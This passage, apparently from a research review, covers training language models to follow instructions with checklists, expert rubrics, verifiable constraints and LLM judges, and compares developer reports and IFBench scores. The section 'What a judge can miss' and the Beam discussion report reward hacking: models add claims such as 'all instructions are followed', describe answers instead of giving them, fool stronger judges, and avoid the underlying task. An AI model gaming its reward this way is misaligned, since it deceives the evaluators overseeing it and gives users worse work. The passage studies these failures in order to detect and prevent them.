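| Skywork reward model | 75.8% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Same judge, no checklist | 73.0% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% |
| Checklist | 77.3% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% |

Training with the same judge raised every score when the judge used a checklist and lowered every score when it did not. The gains with a checklist were largest on InFoBench and FollowBench, which include soft constraints. Programs account for only part of the difference, since RLCF without them still reached 73.8% on FollowBench. The gain on IFEval was smaller under the strict variant, where the score rose only from 72.5% to 72.6%.

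FollowBench's category scores suggest that the improvement goes beyond format. The score for content constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while format rose four points, style three and situation two. Viswanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. But removing the programs lowered the content score to 55.2% and raised the format score to 68.7%. The opposite would make more sense, because programs mainly help with format. Scores for single categories are probably too noisy to support a detailed explanation.

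Grading each item 25 times took about four days on eight GPUs. Grading five times took less than half as long and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Ten to forty criteria per prompt

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, returned to expert rubrics but used far more criteria. Their training set has 1,000 single-turn prompts, mostly about professional writing and planning, with a median of 19 criteria each. On a companion benchmark of 75 prompts, the best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on only 40.4% of the prompts.

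The experts first put the user's intention into their own words. For example, a user might ask for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, even though the summary shows that the user is past that level. The experts then test each criterion on the judge. They grade an answer by hand and compare their verdict with the judge's. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart", so the experts rewrote the criterion to specify repeated initial stressed consonants.

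Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking enabled, on about 900 of the prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The first row below shows per-criterion accuracy, and the other rows show the share of tasks passed.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same set | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn requests | 34.1% | 40.1% |
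| AdvancedIF, earlier turns | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, all tasks | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

The model improved most at following instructions from earlier in a conversation, even though its training data had no conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over many turns. They have not tested this explanation, and all the results come from one training run.

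The researchers also say that different people wrote AdvancedIF's rubrics. But the researchers work at Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's annotators, so the two sets of rubrics may share conventions. MultiChallenge is the more independent test.

On single-turn AdvancedIF prompts, CALIF raised the score of Qwen3-4B with thinking by 5.1 points without using any rubrics, nearly as much as the 6.0 points from expert rubrics. The starting scores differ by seven points between the two papers, so the tests were not identical. The expert rubrics needed only about 900 prompts, compared with 95,000 for CALIF. Yoon and colleagues didn't test conversations with several turns, where the rubrics helped most.

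### What a judge can miss

A model can learn to raise the judge's score without meeting the criteria. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found answers that ended with claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than a measured rate. In RLCF, early models sometimes described an answer instead of giving one, so every checklist now includes an item on addressing the request directly.

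Testing with a different judge than the one used in training makes such tricks easier to notice. RIFL trained with its own judge and tested with o3-mini. Mehta and colleagues trained with GPT-5-mini and tested on AdvancedIF with o3-mini. Both models come from the same developer and may judge in similar ways.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of training judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had three strong models from different developers recheck the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

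GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered a related topic instead. A second judge may therefore miss some of the same failures as the first. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges also fooled the stronger reference judge.

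In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges check for the required content. They took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Training with such a judge provides little incentive to include the required content.

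Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three strong judges preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little to penalising errors or padding.

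This problem may be smaller for instruction following, where users often forbid things explicitly. RLCF also raised scores on Arena-Hard, whose judge has no checklist, and the gain remained after correcting for style. Mehta and colleagues checked for a loss of quality only by reading a sample of answers from before and after training. They found no consistent decline but reported no comparison without the rubric.

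Giving a judge less to decide also limits its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite correct value, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge evaluates the remaining criteria. A model could extract the walking times of the Ozark hikes and a program could check their order, but a judge would still have to decide whether an invitation sounds like a friendly dragon.

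## What developers report from training released models

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training at a time, usually on small models. Developers' technical reports describe complete training runs, on models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters. These reports can show that a method works at this scale and alongside everything else a model has to learn. They are weaker evidence about which change caused a result, because developers change many things between versions and rarely train a second model for comparison.

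### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

Ai2, the research institute that built IFBench, also develops the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In the last stage of training Tülu 3 (2024), it applied RLVR to constraints like those in IFEval. That stage raised the eight-billion-parameter model's scores by only about one point on IFEval and three on IFBench. Starting from the same checkpoint, IF-RLVR used more constraint types and a run devoted to constraints, and it added about 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench.

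OLMo 3 (2025) included constraint prompts in a wider mix of reinforcement learning tasks. Yoon and colleagues found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that the versions trained on this mix met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers.

### Rufus-Air

In September 2026, researchers at Amazon published *Rufus-Air*, a much more detailed recipe for training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The recipe has eight stages. SFT comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages on tool use. The last stage uses a reward model to improve open-ended answers.

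The instruction-following stage combines two datasets. The first has 14,000 single-turn prompts, which the researchers made as follows:

1. They wrote a pool of single constraints by hand.
2. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, expanded these into instructions with two to six constraints each and wrote a checker for every constraint.
3. They attached the instructions to existing user requests.
4. They dropped prompts on which the model in training already passed at least seven of eight attempts, and those on which the teacher failed all of its four attempts.

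The last filter removes impossible combinations and checkers that reject every answer. It is less likely to catch a checker that is too lenient, because a lenient checker helps the teacher pass.

The second dataset has 13,000 conversations, with an average of 6.1 turns and 2.7 criteria for the final answer. One model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail, for instance by revising earlier requirements or adding distractions. Several other models take turns as the assistant, so that the conversations don't all reflect one model's style. Some conversations also have a system prompt that the assistant must follow even when the user challenges it. Programs check the criteria they can, and a judge checks the rest.

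Both datasets use the all-pass reward. The model trained with GRPO on the two datasets together for 90 steps of 256 prompts, less than one pass through the data. The reward was still rising when training stopped. The table shows the scores before and after this stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
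| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The gain on IFBench amounts to 42 of its 300 prompts, and the score was already high before this stage. The stage apparently didn't harm reasoning. The 1.2-point drop on AIME, which has 30 problems, is about a third of one problem. The GPQA gain is about six questions, but it isn't good evidence of improvement, since the same checkpoint scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another.

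MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF include many requirements that need a judge, so the model improved on more than formatting. How much the checkable constraints contributed is unclear, because the model also trained directly on long conversations and system prompts from the second dataset. A training run on the 14,000 single-turn prompts alone would show whether practice with checkers improves scores on these tests.

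### What the other stages contributed

GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, from other developers, started from the same base model as Rufus-Air. Tested in the same way, GLM-4.5-Air scored 33.6% on IFBench and INTELLECT-3 scored 29.3%, compared with 76.9% for the finished Rufus-Air. The difference must therefore come from the later training.

The constraint stage accounts for only part of Rufus-Air's final score. The model scored 57.8% after SFT on nine million examples from public datasets, and 63.8% after the reasoning and coding stages, neither of which targeted constraints. The researchers also report that the constraint stage brought larger gains when it followed the reasoning stage than when it followed SFT directly, especially on AdvancedIF. They give no figures, but the result fits their explanation that a model has to reason about complex instructions before it answers.

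Later training can also weaken constraint following. In trial runs of the final stage, two of the candidate prompt sets made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers found that their reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints, so they left instruction-following prompts out of this stage. In the run they kept, the IFBench score barely changed.

*Rufus-Air* does not report response quality before and after the stage. On the single-turn prompts, the reward depends only on the checkers, much as in the experiments that produced answers such as "config", but the researchers saw no serious reward hacking. Average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. The researchers attribute the shorter final answers to rewarding only what an answer must contain. When they also rewarded optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, the model wrote long,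 repetitive answers that tried to cover as many criteria as possible.

Shorter answers can mean less padding or less content, and the published tests don't show which. Before the final stage, the model won 38.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. The final stage raised this to 53.0%, still below GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3%. But three other stages came between the constraint training and the 38.6% measurement, so the constraint training may have had little to do with that low score.

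### Beam

Beam, an open model that the company Reflection announced in October 2026, is larger, with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two separately trained versions, one specialising in code, science and tool use, and the other in conversation, safety and following instructions. A third model then learns from these two teachers by writing its own answers and matching the teachers' probabilities for each token. On instruction-following prompts, each teacher supervises about half of the answers.

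Reflection's training on hard constraints starts from an adapted version of AutoIF, the pipeline in which a language model writes constraints and their checkers. The constraints cover length, format, vocabulary, capitalisation, punctuation, templates for sentences or sections, and patterns of order or repetition. Reflection combined them with user requests from WildChat. It put the constraints in the developer's message for 70% of the prompts and in the user's message for the rest, so the model practised following both. It then removed malformed constraints, unreliable checkers, constraints that didn't suit the request, and prompts that were trivial for the starting model.

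Reflection rewards an answer only if it passes the checker and a judge decides that it addresses the request. Reflection added the judge because training with checkers alone led the model to avoid the underlying task. That result supports the findings on response quality from smaller models. IFDecorator had used a similar condition. Reflection gives no figures for how well the judge worked in Beam.

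Another set of prompts, which Reflection bought from data companies, covers soft constraints in tasks such as editing, planning and summarising. The prompts average about 22 criteria each, and a judge assesses them. Here too, the model earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. Reflection found that this rule produced more answers that met every criterion than averaging the reward across criteria or mixing the two rules. He and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with RIFL.

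The result may not extend to weaker models. If a model meets each of 22 criteria 90% of the time, independently, about 10% of its answers meet all of them and earn the reward. At 80%, fewer than 1% do. *Rufus-Air* also used the all-pass reward successfully, but with fewer criteria per prompt and after removing prompts that its teacher could not solve.

Beam also trained on conversations in which constraints change. The model has to keep a standing instruction, apply a conditional one only when its condition holds, combine a lasting constraint with one that applies to a single turn, and replace an old instruction with a new one. Reflection does not report separate results for this part of the training.

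### Whether IFBench was held out from Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives an IFBench gain of 24.7% during reinforcement learning, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The version trained on instructions scored 77.3%. If that was the score at the end of the run, the starting score was about 53% if the gain is in percentage points, or about 62% if it is relative. Either gain is substantial, but it results from the whole run, which also trained the model on accuracy, helpfulness, safety and long documents.

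Reflection calls IFBench held-out. Its filter for test material, however, works on the text of prompts and not on types of constraint. The filter breaks each prompt into overlapping sequences of seven characters and compares the sequences in two prompts:

similarity = sequences in both prompts / sequences in either prompt

If one of the prompts belongs to a test, a similarity of 0.80 or more counts as a match. Suppose a training prompt and a test prompt are each 120 characters long and share a 60-character constraint but nothing else. They have 54 of 174 sequences in common, so their similarity is 0.31, and the training prompt stays even though its constraint also appears in the test.

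The filter therefore keeps out copies of IFBench prompts but allows IFBench's constraint types. Reflection also trained on kinds of constraint, such as vocabulary and repetition patterns, that resemble several IFBench categories. Without a list of the training constraints, readers cannot tell how many of IFBench's 58 types were new to Beam.

*Rufus-Air* has the same limitation. Its filter samples about 20 eight-word phrases from each test prompt and removes training examples that contain at least half of them. It removed 130 SFT examples that matched IFBench prompts, so text very close to the test was already in public datasets. The filter would often miss an example that applies a test constraint to a new request, especially when the request is longer than the constraint.

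### A before-and-after test of Nemotron 3.5 Super

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives less detail about the recipe but more about the uncertainty of its results. It compares the model before and after a run called RL-Constraints:

| Test | Before | After | Gain, with 95% interval | Tasks better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instruction following | 59.2 | 66.8 | 7.6 (3.6 to 11.7) | 107 / 61 / 234 |
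| Instruction retention | 74.8 | 81.2 | 6.3 (2.9 to 10.3) | 23 / 5 / 41 |

The first test has 402 tasks, the same number as the single-turn part of AdvancedIF, so it is probably that benchmark. Both intervals exclude zero, so the gains probably don't depend on a few lucky tasks, but the intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

On the first test, the model improved on 107 tasks but got worse on 61, which an average would not show. Some of these changes are presumably random variation between attempts, but a user whose prompts resemble those 61 tasks might not notice any benefit from the training.

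### Current IFBench scores

In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Several open models now score around 80%. In the table, the figures for Rufus-Air, Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.5-Air come from *Rufus-Air*, and the others from *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 82.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 81.7% |
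| Inkling | 79.8% |
| Beam | 79.6% |
| Rufus-Air | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 33.6% |

The order of the top four means little, because the gap between first and fourth is about ten prompts and the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of more than two points. Differences in test conditions add to the uncertainty. The finished Rufus-Air scored 76.9% in the main evaluation and 80.7% in the one its developers ran during the final stage, a larger gap than the one between Qwen 3.8 Max and Beam.

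Models have improved at meeting IFBench's constraints. The rise in scores from below 50% to about 80% is far too large to be noise, and the test prompts have not become easier. It is harder to tell whether models would do as well on constraints that nobody has used for training.

*All evaluations*, a page by the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes IFBench's constraints as "out-of-domain". That description was fair for the experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, apart from the near-duplicates in their training list. Whether it is fair for a released model depends on what the developer trained on. IFBench and IFTrain are both public, and a pipeline such as AutoIF can produce similar constraints unintentionally.

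Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-120B scored 69.0%, although it came out in August 2025, soon after IFBench appeared, and its developer had little time to train on IFTrain. General reasoning ability may explain some of this score, and may also explain the six points that Rufus-Air gained during its reasoning and coding stages. But GLM-4.5-Air, a reasoning model from about the same time, scored only 33.6%, so reasoning ability alone is not enough.

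A score of 80% on IFBench also covers only part of what users ask for, since the benchmark has neither long lists nor soft constraints. While testing the merged Beam model on reasoning problems placed inside conversational prompts, Reflection noticed that models sometimes ignored a small change to the prompt, such as a different output format, until they were given stronger cues. A model can therefore miss a constraint that accompanies a hard problem even if it easily satisfies the same constraint in a typical instruction-following prompt.
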